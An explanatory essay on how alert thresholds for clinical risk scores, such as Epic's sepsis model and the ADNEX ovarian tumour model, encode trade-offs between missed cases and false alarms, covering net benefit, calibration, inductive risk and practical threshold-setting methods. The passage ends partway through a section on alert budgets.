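# Who chooses the alert threshold: the value judgements in risk scores, from sepsis alerts to AI flagging systems

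## From a risk score to an alert

An alert threshold is the value a risk score must reach before a computer system notifies somebody. The risk score is a number that a model gives each person or item to rank how likely something is, such as that a hospital patient has sepsis or that a face on a security camera belongs to a wanted man. Hospitals, police forces, online platforms and AI companies all run such systems. In each one, someone has to choose the threshold, and that choice determines how many real cases the system misses and how many false alarms people have to deal with. A better model eases this trade-off but can't remove it as long as some healthy patients score higher than some sick ones.

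Sepsis alerts are a good place to study it, because a hospital usually learns within days who was really ill.

### Sepsis, and why hours matter

*Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guideline (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), defines sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection. Common signs such as fever, a fast heart rate, rapid breathing and confusion have many other causes, and no single test can confirm sepsis or rule it out. At least 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year, and one in three adults who die in a hospital had it during their stay, according to *About Sepsis*, a page from the CDC, the US public health agency.

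Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, and the case for computer alerts rests on the belief that earlier treatment saves lives. Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017), in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, examined 49,331 patients at 149 New York hospitals after the state made sepsis protocols compulsory. Each hour of delay before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital. When staff took six hours to complete blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics, mortality was about 3 percentage points higher than when they finished within an hour.

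Nobody assigned those delays at random, though, and patients who wait longer may differ in other ways. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, a study of 15,317 emergency patients, found that 35.9% of those who got antibiotics within an hour died in hospital, against 47.4% of those who waited longer. But after adjustment for severity of illness and other differences, the early group's hazard of death was only about 6% lower. The risk rose more noticeably once the delay passed about three hours.

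Randomised trials would settle whether earlier treatment saves lives, but Prescott and colleagues found only two relevant ones. Neither showed fewer deaths with earlier treatment, although both enrolled mainly patients without septic shock (sepsis in which the circulation is failing), and the early and late groups got their antibiotics well under three hours apart. The guideline panel rates the overall evidence as very low certainty. It still recommends antibiotics within an hour for septic shock and for probable sepsis, and allows up to three hours of investigation where sepsis is merely possible. Late diagnosis therefore probably does harm, most of all to the sickest patients, but the harm is hard to quantify, and anyone who sets an alert threshold has to work with that uncertainty.

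False alarms do harm too. A nurse leaves one patient to check another, and a doctor may give the second patient antibiotics they don't need. Needless antibiotics help to breed resistant bacteria, and the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Sepsis* (2024) attributes 1.27 million deaths in 2019 directly to antimicrobial resistance.

### How the software raises an alert

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, builds a sepsis model into its software. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model combines 66 features of a patient's record into a score between 0 and 100, which it updates every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability, so a score of 25 does not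 mean a 25% chance of sepsis.

The software then compares the score with the threshold and, if the score is high enough, shows the clinician an alert that suggests considering treatment for sepsis. The clinician can act on the alert or override it, which means dismissing it without following the recommendation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, but that each health system picks its own.

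### One thousand invented patients

The figures in this example are invented. A hospital has 1,000 patients, and 50 of them have sepsis or will soon develop it, so the base rate, or prevalence, is 5%. The hospital is considering two thresholds for one model. For now, each patient counts once, as flagged or not flagged, depending on whether their score ever reached the threshold.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
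|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients flagged | 30 | 42 |
| Sepsis patients missed | 20 | 8 |
| False alarms | 150 | 380 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 84% |
| Specificity | 84% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 17% | 10% |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that trigger an alert, here 30 of 50 at the strict threshold. Specificity is the share of non-cases that trigger no alert, here 800 of the 950 patients without sepsis. Together they make up the operating point, the pair of values that a given threshold produces in a given population. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that both measures are calculated from known outcomes, but nobody knows the outcome when the alert fires. The nurse who sees the alert therefore needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are real cases,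 here 30 of 180.

The alert burden is the total number of alerts, true and false, that people must read or act on in a given time. When the hospital loosens the threshold, the burden rises from 180 to 422. The looser threshold flags 12 more patients with sepsis, but it also produces 230 more false alarms, about 19 for each extra sepsis case flagged.

A ward with staff to spare might gladly check 19 people to find one more case of sepsis, but a ward with two nurses on a night shift might reasonably refuse. Neither the table nor any further statistic about the model can settle whether the extra checks are worthwhile. That depends on how many false alarms one accepts in return for one more true alert.

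Once somebody supplies an exchange rate, the arithmetic is easy. Net benefit is the number of true alerts minus the false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by the exchange rate, per person scored. Suppose the hospital will accept 10 false alarms for one more true alert, so that each false alarm counts as a tenth of a true one. The strict threshold then scores (30 − 15)/1,000, or 0.015, and the loose one (42 − 38)/1,000, or 0.004. Strict wins. If the hospital will accept 30, the strict threshold scores 0.025 and the loose one about 0.029, and loose wins. The model and the patients are the same in both calculations. (When the score is a true probability, a short formula even turns the exchange rate into a threshold.)

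Van Calster and colleagues therefore want the threshold to rest on medical rather than statistical arguments, and they add that the weights may vary with the patient, the health system and even the clinician. Philosophers of science call the general problem inductive risk: the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim. The strength of evidence required depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be. Sending an alert implies that the evidence for "this patient may have sepsis" is strong enough to justify interrupting someone. Whether it is strong enough depends on the consequences of a false alarm and of a missed case.

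The table also assumes that clinicians respond to the 422nd alert as they did to the first, but they may not. People respond less as alerts become frequent, repeated or unreliable (alert fatigue), and nine in ten alerts at the loose threshold are false. If staff start to override alerts by habit, they will fail to act on some of the 12 extra cases that this threshold catches.

### The same threshold with a different base rate

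Even with the same strict threshold, with its sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 84%, the PPV depends on how common sepsis is among the patients. On a unit where 200 in 1,000 have sepsis, there would be 120 true alerts and about 126 false ones, for a PPV of 49%. Among healthier patients, where only 10 in 1,000 have it, there would be 6 true alerts and about 156 false ones, and the PPV would drop to 4%. The model would be just as good at telling the two groups apart, but there would be fewer patients with sepsis to find and more without it to flag by mistake.

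Real ambulance crews face this problem. Prescott and colleagues cite a comparison of screening scores across 221,429 ambulance records. NEWS2, a score that staff calculate from routine observations such as pulse and breathing rate, performed best. Its sensitivity was 73% and its specificity 82%, slightly better overall than the invented hospital's strict threshold. Its PPV was 6.5%, or roughly 14 false alarms for every true one. Those figures imply that fewer than 2 in 100 of the patients had sepsis. The high rate of false positives was one reason the panel did not recommend a particular tool for ambulances.

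### What AUROC leaves open

Suppliers and researchers often sum up a model in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC for short). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the share of non-cases flagged, for every possible threshold. Both of the invented hospital's operating points lie on the same curve, and straight lines drawn through them give an area of about 0.77. This area is the same whichever threshold the hospital adopts, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. Van Calster and colleagues say there is no AUROC above which a model can be called "useful".

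AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. In a well-calibrated model, 10 of every 100 patients given a 10% risk turn out to have the condition. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but a patient in serious danger would now appear to be at almost no risk. Van Calster and colleagues give a milder example of miscalibration in ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on data from 894 women recruited years after those in the development data. Testing a model on patients or data from outside the setting in which it was built is called external validation. ADNEX ranked the women very well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but 23% more of the tumours were malignant than it had predicted. A clinic that used a fixed threshold of 10% risk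 to decide on surgery would have operated on a different group of women from the one it intended.

### Counting patients or counting scores

So far each patient has been counted once, but a model that rescores everyone every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient per day, or 96,000 a day for the invented hospital. The table doesn't show whether one of the 150 false-alarm patients crossed the threshold once or forty times. Whether an alert counts as correct also depends on timing. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold on Monday and sepsis sets in on Thursday. If the study counts patients, the Monday alert is either a success or ignored, depending on the study's rules. If it counts each score and checks only the next eight hours for sepsis, the same alert is a false alarm.

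Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's model both per patient and per score, using the same 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area and a threshold of 25. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays. Per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or 6 false alerts for every true one. For the count per score, they took the highest recent score at each hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC was then 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

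Part of the gap is because the two counts measure different things, but Tuttle and colleagues argue that the count per patient is also biased in the model's favour. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and excludes any earlier false alerts. Choosing those eight hours requires knowing when sepsis began, which no clinician knows at the time. For patients without sepsis, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted under five hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

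Wong and colleagues found a similar gap in 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. They set each site's threshold so that 60% of sepsis patients would trigger an alert. The PPV was 13% to 26% per patient, but 2% to 4% per score with a four-hour window. Only 25% to 44% of the scores in the four hours before sepsis were above the threshold. The ranking held up better than in Boston, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 per score, so the size of the drop depends on the hospital, the version of the model and the time window.

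Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for some hours after the first. When Wong and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence, the alert burden fell substantially but the PPV stayed low. Tuttle and colleagues tried the same and saw the AUROC fall to 0.53, barely better than chance. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, and the silence that follows can cover the hours when an alert would have been useful.

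The right count depends on what the alert is for. If a high score puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, the hospital can count over the whole stay, where Wong and colleagues found 4 to 8 alerts for each true one. If the alert is meant to make a doctor act now, the count over the next 12 hours is closer to the doctor's experience, and that figure was 21 to 35. A hospital that chooses its threshold from the whole-stay count but uses the alert to prompt immediate action will get more alerts for each true one than it planned for.

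All these figures also depend on the rule for deciding who had sepsis. Wong and colleagues required signs of organ dysfunction together with an order for a culture and a course of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated therefore counts as not having it, and an alert for that patient counts as false. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that later mark the patient as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, although sepsis rates at their sites did not change after the new model arrived.

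A hospital that switches on such a system trades missed cases against false alarms at some rate, whether or not anyone has discussed it. Epic suggests a starting threshold and the health system picks the final one, but the person who enters it could be a physician, a quality manager or a software analyst. Who should it be, and who has to agree? Do the nurses who answer the alerts know how many false ones somebody decided they should tolerate? And does anyone tell the patients, including the 20 in the invented hospital whose sepsis the strict threshold will miss?

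## What a threshold says about misses and false alarms

The formula that turns an exchange rate into a threshold also works in reverse. Anyone who knows a hospital's threshold on a calibrated score can calculate how many false alarms the hospital accepts for one more true alert, even if nobody there ever discussed that trade-off.

### From costs to a threshold

Take a patient who has the disease with probability p. If the system raises an alert, it will be a true alert with probability p and a false alarm with probability 1 − p. If the system stays silent, the silence will be a miss with probability p and correct with probability 1 − p. Give each of these four outcomes a cost, in any unit. The average cost of alerting is

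p × (cost of a true alert) + (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

and the average cost of silence is

p × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (cost of a correct silence).

The system should alert when alerting costs less. A correct silence usually costs nothing. A true alert does have a cost, because some patients do badly even when doctors treat them, so its benefit is the cost of a miss minus the cost of a true alert. Alerting is then cheaper whenever p × benefit exceeds (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm. The threshold t is the risk at which the two are equal:

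t / (1 − t) = (cost of a false alarm) / (benefit of a true alert)

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work through an example with ADNEX, an ovarian tumour model, where an alert means recommending surgery. They score each outcome by the percentage of women who die or suffer severe harm. Their estimates are 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that surgeons find and treat, 5 for a needless operation, and 0 for a benign tumour when the woman has only the ultrasound scan. Surgery therefore reduces harm by 95 − 15 = 80 if the tumour is cancer and adds 5 if it is benign, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. For a woman with a 10% risk of cancer, the average harm is 6 with surgery and 9.5 without it, so she should have the operation. For a woman with a 2% risk, it is 5.2 with surgery and 1.9 without it, so she shouldn't.

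The value judgements are in the weights given to misses and false alarms. Counting everyone who "dies or suffers severe harm" treats a wound that reopens after a needless operation as equal to a death from cancer. Someone who thinks the death is far worse would probably choose a threshold below 6%. Wynants and colleagues note that a health system with long waiting lists might instead give more weight to false alarms, because each needless referral delays a patient who needs care. If a false alarm counts as 10 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 11%.

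The threshold also depends on what the alert leads to. Surgery needs a higher threshold than a scan. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, quote a set of costs for colorectal cancer in which a miss costs 100, a true alert 11 and a false alarm 1, even though a false alarm carries a risk of bleeding or a perforated colon. These costs give a threshold of 1/90, or about 1.1%.

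A sepsis alert requires even less than that, at least at first, since someone only has to check the patient. But the benefit of a true alert is also smaller than the full harm of late treatment. An alert does no good if staff have already noticed the sepsis or if they ignore the alert, and there is only weak evidence on how much earlier antibiotics help. A hospital could therefore defend very different thresholds. The two exchange rates tried on the invented hospital, 10 and 30 false alarms for one more true alert, correspond to risk thresholds of about 9% and 3%.

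### Reading a threshold backwards

Running the rule in reverse means dividing the chance of no disease at the threshold by the chance of disease. A threshold of 6% gives 94/6, or about 16 false alarms for each true alert. A threshold of 10% gives 9, and a threshold of 50% gives 1.

This number describes the patients right at the threshold. It's easy to confuse with the positive predictive value (PPV), which averages over everyone above the threshold. In the data that Wynants and colleagues used, 64% of the women above the 6% threshold had cancer, so surgeons would perform roughly one needless operation for every two useful ones. But among women whose risk is exactly 6%, about 16 in 17 have a benign tumour, and anyone who adopts the threshold is committed to operating on them too. A high PPV can therefore hide a willingness to accept many false alarms for each cancer found at the threshold.

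The reverse calculation is most useful when nobody has explained a threshold. American guidelines recommend some form of preventive treatment for healthy women whose predicted five-year risk of breast cancer is above 1.7%. That implies treating about 58 women who would not have developed the disease in that time for each one who would. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2026) report finding no explanation of the 1.7% in the guideline's documentation. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the cost rule in 1975, but Dominitz and Manski conclude from the later literature that people who set thresholds have generally not used it.

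The reverse calculation gives the exchange rate that a threshold implies, which may not be one that anybody holds. The panel behind the 1.7% might be content with the figure of 58 or startled by it, but either way they would have a specific number to debate.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit, which the invented hospital calculated from a stated exchange rate, can use the threshold instead:

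net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false alarms and n the number of people scored. The last factor is the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of a true alert. At a threshold of 10%, this factor is 1/9.

Van Calster and colleagues report results for ADNEX at that threshold in 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The model flagged 414 of those cancers and missed 20, and it also flagged 164 women whose tumours were benign. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.443.

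That figure needs to be compared with the net benefit of giving everybody the more extensive operation, or giving it to nobody. Operating on nobody has a net benefit of 0. Operating on everybody finds all 434 cancers but leads to 460 needless operations, for a net benefit of 0.428, which the model beats by about 0.014. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, explain that a gain of 0.01 is equivalent to one more correctly identified case per 100 people, with no change in false alarms, so the gain here is about one and a half cases per 100 women. Compared with operating on everybody, the model spares 296 women a needless operation and misses 20 cancers, or about 15 women spared for each miss. A clinic that accepts only 9 needless operations per cancer should therefore use the model, while one that would accept 20 should operate on everybody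 rather than use this cut-off.

A decision curve repeats the net benefit calculation for a range of thresholds. For each threshold t, the analyst flags everyone with a risk of t or more, calculates net benefit using the weight for that t, and plots the result. Two more lines show the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. A model is worth using where its curve lies above both. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than either policy at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so clinicians who disagree about the right threshold within that range can still agree to use the model.

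The curve can't be used to choose a threshold, so readers need to know how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss before they read it. Net benefit is usually highest at the left of the plot because false alarms count for little there, and Millard and colleagues warn against comparing its values at different thresholds without further assumptions.

Net benefit also doesn't measure what a particular false alarm does to people. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts which neurological intensive-care patients will die in hospital. The decision curve suggested that the model beat both default policies, yet nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high risk survived to leave hospital. Such a false alarm could lead doctors to give up on treatment too early, a harm that the analysis did not include. The researchers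 say nobody should use the threshold to limit treatment.

### Rules that look neutral

Many researchers prefer to derive the threshold from the data. A common method is to maximise Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index gives the two measures equal weight, but they are shares of groups of very different sizes. In the invented hospital, with 50 sepsis patients and 950 others, one more true alert raises sensitivity by 1/50 and one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1/950. Youden's index therefore counts one true alert as equal to 19 false alarms. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one adds just over 19 false alarms for each extra case detected, so the index is nearly the same for both, at 0.44.

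In general, the implied exchange rate is the number of non-cases divided by the number of cases, so for a calibrated score the best cut-off by this rule is the base rate. A miss counts 13 times as much as a false alarm where 7% of patients have sepsis, and 49 times as much where 2% have it, even if the illness and the nurses' workload are the same in both places. Van Calster and colleagues call the method inconsistent with decision theory, and it's hard to see why a missed case should matter nearly four times as much on a ward where sepsis is rarer.

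Maximising accuracy, the share of people classified correctly, is a different value judgement because it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. For a calibrated score, this means a threshold of 50%. At the invented hospital, the strict threshold classifies 83% of patients correctly and the loose one 61%. Switching the system off would classify 95% correctly, more than either threshold, because 950 of the 1,000 patients don't have sepsis.

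The choice of threshold makes a large difference to patients. The table converts the error rates Wynants and colleagues report for ADNEX into numbers per 1,000 women, 410 of whom have cancer.

| Threshold | Reason for choosing it | False alarms accepted per extra true alert | Cancers missed | Needless operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Estimated costs | 16 | 8 | 230 |
| 31% | Fewest errors in these data | 2.2 | 49 | 89 |
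| 41% | Equal to the base rate | 1.4 | 70 | 71 |
| 50% | Equal costs for both errors | 1 | 98 | 59 |

A researcher who simply minimised errors would choose 31% and miss 41 more cancers than the cost-based threshold does, in return for 141 fewer needless operations. By the costs that Wynants and colleagues estimated, the extra misses do more than four times as much harm as the spared operations prevent. (With a perfectly calibrated score the fewest errors would have come at 50%. Wynants and colleagues point out that a different sample can produce a different "optimal" threshold, especially a small one.)

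Van Calster and colleagues object to targets such as "find at least 90% of the cancers", although these sound more like medical decisions. They argue that the threshold needed to reach such a target varies with the model and the base rate, so nobody chooses how many false alarms to accept for each extra case found.

Accuracy is still the standard measure in much of machine learning. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. More than half of the relevant papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, used accuracy. Flores and colleagues use prostate cancer to illustrate the problem with this measure, since a miss can mean death and needless treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. Under their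 model, a doctor who maximises accuracy treats erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death. Few patients have agreed to that weighting, and different patients would weigh the two harms differently.

Measures that don't require choosing a threshold still weigh misses against false alarms. Flores and colleagues draw on earlier work showing that, for calibrated scores, AUROC amounts to an average loss over many thresholds, with more weight on those where the model gives more scores. The relative importance of misses and false alarms therefore depends, in effect, on the model. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, weights all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally, including those above 90%, which make sense only if a false alarm is at least nine times as bad as a miss. Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over the range that people in the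 field find plausible, say 5% to 20%. This seems a sensible compromise for comparing models before anyone has decided how bad each error is, though someone still has to choose the range.

### Can scientists just report the probability?

Rudner's argument about inductive risk, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concludes that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work. If they make them without noticing, he says, they leave part of their method "scientifically out of control". A researcher today who maximises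 accuracy by habit makes such a judgement without noticing.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, grants that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, but argues that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them. Suppose the hypothesis is that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence may be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not for vaccinating children, and the hypothesis does not specify who will get the vaccine, so no single decision to accept it could be right for both uses. The scientist should therefore report the probability and let whoever acts on it weigh the consequences. Jeffrey does not consider this a fully satisfactory account of science, but thinks it follows from Rudner's argument.

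Under Jeffrey's proposal, the developer of a risk score would report an 8% risk, for example, and the clinician would decide what to do about it. Dominitz and Manski give conditions under which this division of labour loses nothing. They measure a decision rule by its maximum regret, the most welfare it could lose under any possible pattern of risks, compared with the choices of someone who knew the true risks. If the model is correct, the data are unlimited, and each decision-maker applies the threshold that fits how they weigh misses against false alarms, the maximum regret is zero. This holds for any weighting, so the researcher doesn't need to know which one they use. Even with only 40 observations, in a simulation with four types of patient, the maximum regret was 0.04 on a scale where 1 is the gap between untreated disease and full health.

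When there is time to talk, reporting the probability works well. Wynants and colleagues give the example of couples who have trouble conceiving. An estimated chance of pregnancy is useful to them without any cut-off.

An alert, unlike a score, is already an action. A pager either goes off or it doesn't, just as a skater on a frozen lake, in an example Jeffrey himself uses, cannot arrange to fall in only part way if the ice breaks. A hospital could switch off its alerts and show only the score in the patient's record. Each nurse would then apply their own threshold, and a nurse too busy to open the record would in effect set it too high for any patient to reach. The hospital would still be trading misses against false alarms, but the rate would vary from shift to shift and nobody could inspect it. That may be acceptable on a quiet ward with experienced staff. But Wynants and colleagues accept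 that emergency medicine leaves little room for deliberation, and that risk groups tied to a recommended action make decisions easier.

Showing only the score therefore hands the value judgement to the clinician, but it may not free the developer from making one. Rudner argued that reporting a probability of 8% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 8%, which also requires a judgement about how bad an error would be. As it stands, this argument is weak, because a person can believe something to a degree of 8% without accepting a further claim about that degree. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault the argument, but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. The form of Epic's sepsis score also matters, because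 the score is not a probability, so a clinician who sees it does not get what Jeffrey wanted scientists to report.

The philosopher Heather Douglas gives a better answer to Jeffrey in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, where she argues that values cannot be shut out even when scientists are justifying their claims. Scientists can go wrong before they have a probability to report, for example when they choose a method or classify an unclear observation, and the consequences of error matter to those choices too. Developers of sepsis models make such a choice when they decide which patients count as having had sepsis. If their definition leaves out unrecognised cases, the model learns nothing about the patients whom an alert might help most.

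The result from Dominitz and Manski also holds only if the model is correct, and real models rarely are. They calculated what happens with an incorrect model, again with four types of patient. When both errors are equally bad, the textbook threshold is 50%. For a logistic regression that did not fit the true risks, the maximum regret was 0.31 at that threshold and fell to 0.26 when they raised it to 60%. So with a faulty model, the person who sets the threshold needs to know how the model was built, and the developer needs to know something about how bad each error is. How much this matters depends on how wrong the model could be. When Dominitz and Manski assumed that risk never fell from one type of patient to the next, the maximum regret was only 0.05, and moving the threshold did not reduce it.

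### One threshold for people with different costs

People weigh misses and false alarms differently, so the formula gives them different thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians in several countries produced thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses 5% accepts 19 needless extensive operations to treat one more cancer, while one who uses 40% accepts only 1.5. Wynants and colleagues add that doctors and patients tend to weigh these outcomes differently, and that the patients' view ultimately matters more.

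Dominitz and Manski show that applying one threshold to everybody can be worse than ignoring the model. Suppose that half of all patients tolerate a treatment well and should have it if their risk is above 20%, while the other half tolerate it badly and should have it only if their risk is above 80%. A doctor with no predictions could treat everyone in the first half and no one in the second, for a maximum regret of 0.2. If the doctor had perfect predictions but had to use a single threshold of 50%, the maximum regret would be 0.3, because patients who tolerate the treatment well would go without it at risks just under 50%, and patients who tolerate it badly would receive it at risks just over 50%.

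This worst case arises only if many patients have risks close to 50%. If nearly everyone's risk were under 10% or over 90%, the single threshold would do no harm. Still, it shows that better predictions can't make up for a threshold that ignores large differences in what is at stake. Some guidelines account for such differences. American advice on colorectal cancer screening implies a higher threshold for people aged 76 to 85 than for those aged 50 to 75, and after 85 the harms of screening are likely to outweigh any benefit. But the breast-cancer threshold of 1.7% is the same whatever a woman's age or other illnesses.

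### When the score is not a true probability

The formula gives the correct exchange rate for a threshold only if the score is calibrated. ADNEX underestimated risk in the group that Van Calster and colleagues studied, where the odds of cancer were on average about 2.2 times what the model predicted. A woman with a predicted risk of 10% would have had a true risk of roughly 20%. A clinic using the 10% threshold would have believed it was accepting nine needless operations for one more cancer treated, when it was really accepting about four. For a clinic willing to accept nine, the cut-off with the lowest expected loss in those data was 6%.

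That correction is possible only after the outcomes are known. Rothblum and Yona ask what a hospital should do beforehand, when it expects some error but can't tell in which direction. Suppose the harms and benefits of treatment imply a threshold of 5%, and a patient has a predicted risk of 4%. If the prediction is right, the patient should go untreated. But at that threshold, the benefit of treating a true case is 19 times the harm of treating a healthy person, so an underestimate would do much more harm than an overestimate. The threshold that minimises the worst-case regret is therefore lower than 5% when the expected error is large enough. In tests on predicting complications after traumatic brain injury, their adjusted threshold gave better results than the standard one in some realistic situations.

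The formula does not apply to Epic's score, so a threshold of 25 does not imply three false alarms for each true alert. A hospital can still find out what trade-off it is accepting by counting how many patients with scores around 25 turned out to have sepsis, or by lowering the threshold a little on past records and seeing how many true alerts and false alarms that adds. If the invented hospital moves from the strict threshold to the loose one, it is accepting at least 19 false alarms for each extra case, whatever units the score is in.

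## How thresholds are picked in practice

People who set thresholds usually fix something easy to count, such as the share of cases caught or the number of alerts a day, rather than choosing an exchange rate between false alarms and extra true alerts. They then accept whatever rate results. Seven methods are in use or have recent advocates, and the rates they imply range from less than one false alarm per extra true alert to about 80.

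### A statistical default

A developer can take past patients whose outcomes are known, calculate a summary of accuracy for every possible cut-off, and keep the cut-off with the best result. Youden's index is one such summary. Another is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, which is high only when both are high.

Choosing the cut-off that maximises F1 implicitly sets how many false alarms are acceptable per extra case found. F1 is twice the number of true alerts divided by the sum of all alerts and all real cases. Flagging one more patient with risk p adds an average of 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. For a calibrated score, the cut-off that maximises F1 is therefore half the highest F1 the model can reach. A better model gets a higher cut-off, which allows fewer false alarms per extra case, even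 though a missed case does the same harm whichever model is used.

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a system that estimates, every five minutes, the risk that a cardiac intensive-care patient will die or need a ventilator or drugs to support the circulation within 12 hours. The software's settings contained a threshold of 0.72, labelled as the value that maximised F1, but Boulanger found that "nothing derived it from anything". In a test on past records, only 621 of 160,748 five-minute windows reached 0.72, and the system caught 12.9% of the stays in which a patient deteriorated.

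The model's ranking and calibration were sound, so the usual checks would not have revealed the problem with the threshold. Staff might not have noticed it either, since a system that hardly ever alerts gives them no reason to complain. Setting the threshold at 0.72 on a calibrated score means treating one false alarm as being as bad as two and a half missed deteriorations, which would be a strange view in intensive care.

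Boulanger derived an F1 cut-off of 0.153 from data. It caught 35% of the windows that preceded a deterioration, with a PPV of 28%, and implies a trade-off of about 5.5 false alarms for each additional true alert. Boulanger also tried the cost formula, counting a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm, and got 0.17. The two results are close only by coincidence, since the factor of five was an illustration and Boulanger knows of no measured value for it.

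### A target sensitivity

Clinicians can instead name the share of cases they want to catch, and the developer looks up the cut-off that achieves it. At Intermountain Medical Center in Utah, emergency clinicians asked for a sepsis alert that would find 80% of cases with fewer than 15 false alarms a day, which meant falsely flagging about 7% of patients without sepsis. The hospital chose a cut-off of 0.05 before launch. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2016) then followed the alert for 15 months through 93,773 visits, of which 352 were for severe sepsis or septic shock.

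| Cut-off | Sensitivity | False alarms per day | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.097 | 70.2% | 6.4 | 7.8% |
| 0.050 (used) | 76.4% | 9.6 | 5.8% |
| 0.036 | 80.1% | 12.0 | 4.9% |
| 0.026 | 85.2% | 15.0 | 4.2% |

A cut-off of 0.036 would have met both targets. The hospital used a higher one to avoid alert fatigue, because an earlier rule-based alert had performed worse than expected and the first version of a screening prompt for triage nurses had produced so many false alarms that clinicians stopped engaging with it.

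Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.036 would have found about 13 more patients over the 15 months but caused roughly 1,000 more false alarms, or about 80 for each extra patient found. Raising it to 0.097 would have missed 22 more patients and avoided about 1,500 false alarms, or nearly 70 for each patient missed. By choosing 0.05, the hospital in effect accepted 70 false alarms to find one more patient, but not 80. If the score were a true probability, a threshold of 0.05 would imply accepting 19, but Brown and colleagues warn that this type of model is poorly calibrated. Some of the false alarms may have been useful, since the study counted only sepsis severe enough to send a patient straight to intensive care.

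Like the other sensitivity targets that Van Calster and colleagues criticise, the 80% target was chosen without weighing its benefits against its harms. It was set aside when it conflicted with what staff would tolerate. Sensitivity is also hard to hold at 80%. At the same cut-off, it ranged from 64% to 89% from month to month, although each month had fewer than 30 cases.

Still, the clinicians had numbers they could argue about, and Brown and colleagues say the clear targets helped the alert gain acceptance. Clinicians tended to reject alerts that lacked a raised white blood cell count, so the hospital delayed the alert from 60 to 90 minutes after arrival to let more results come in. The delay gave clinicians half an hour less warning and hardly changed accuracy, but they trusted the alerts a good deal more.

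### An alert budget

The ceiling of 15 false alarms a day was already a partial alert budget. *From Sentiment to Signal* (Martin-Loeches and Cai, 2026) proposes an intensive-care system that would flag patients whose written notes are more reassuring than their measurements. The clinical team would agree on the alert budget before anyone trains the model.

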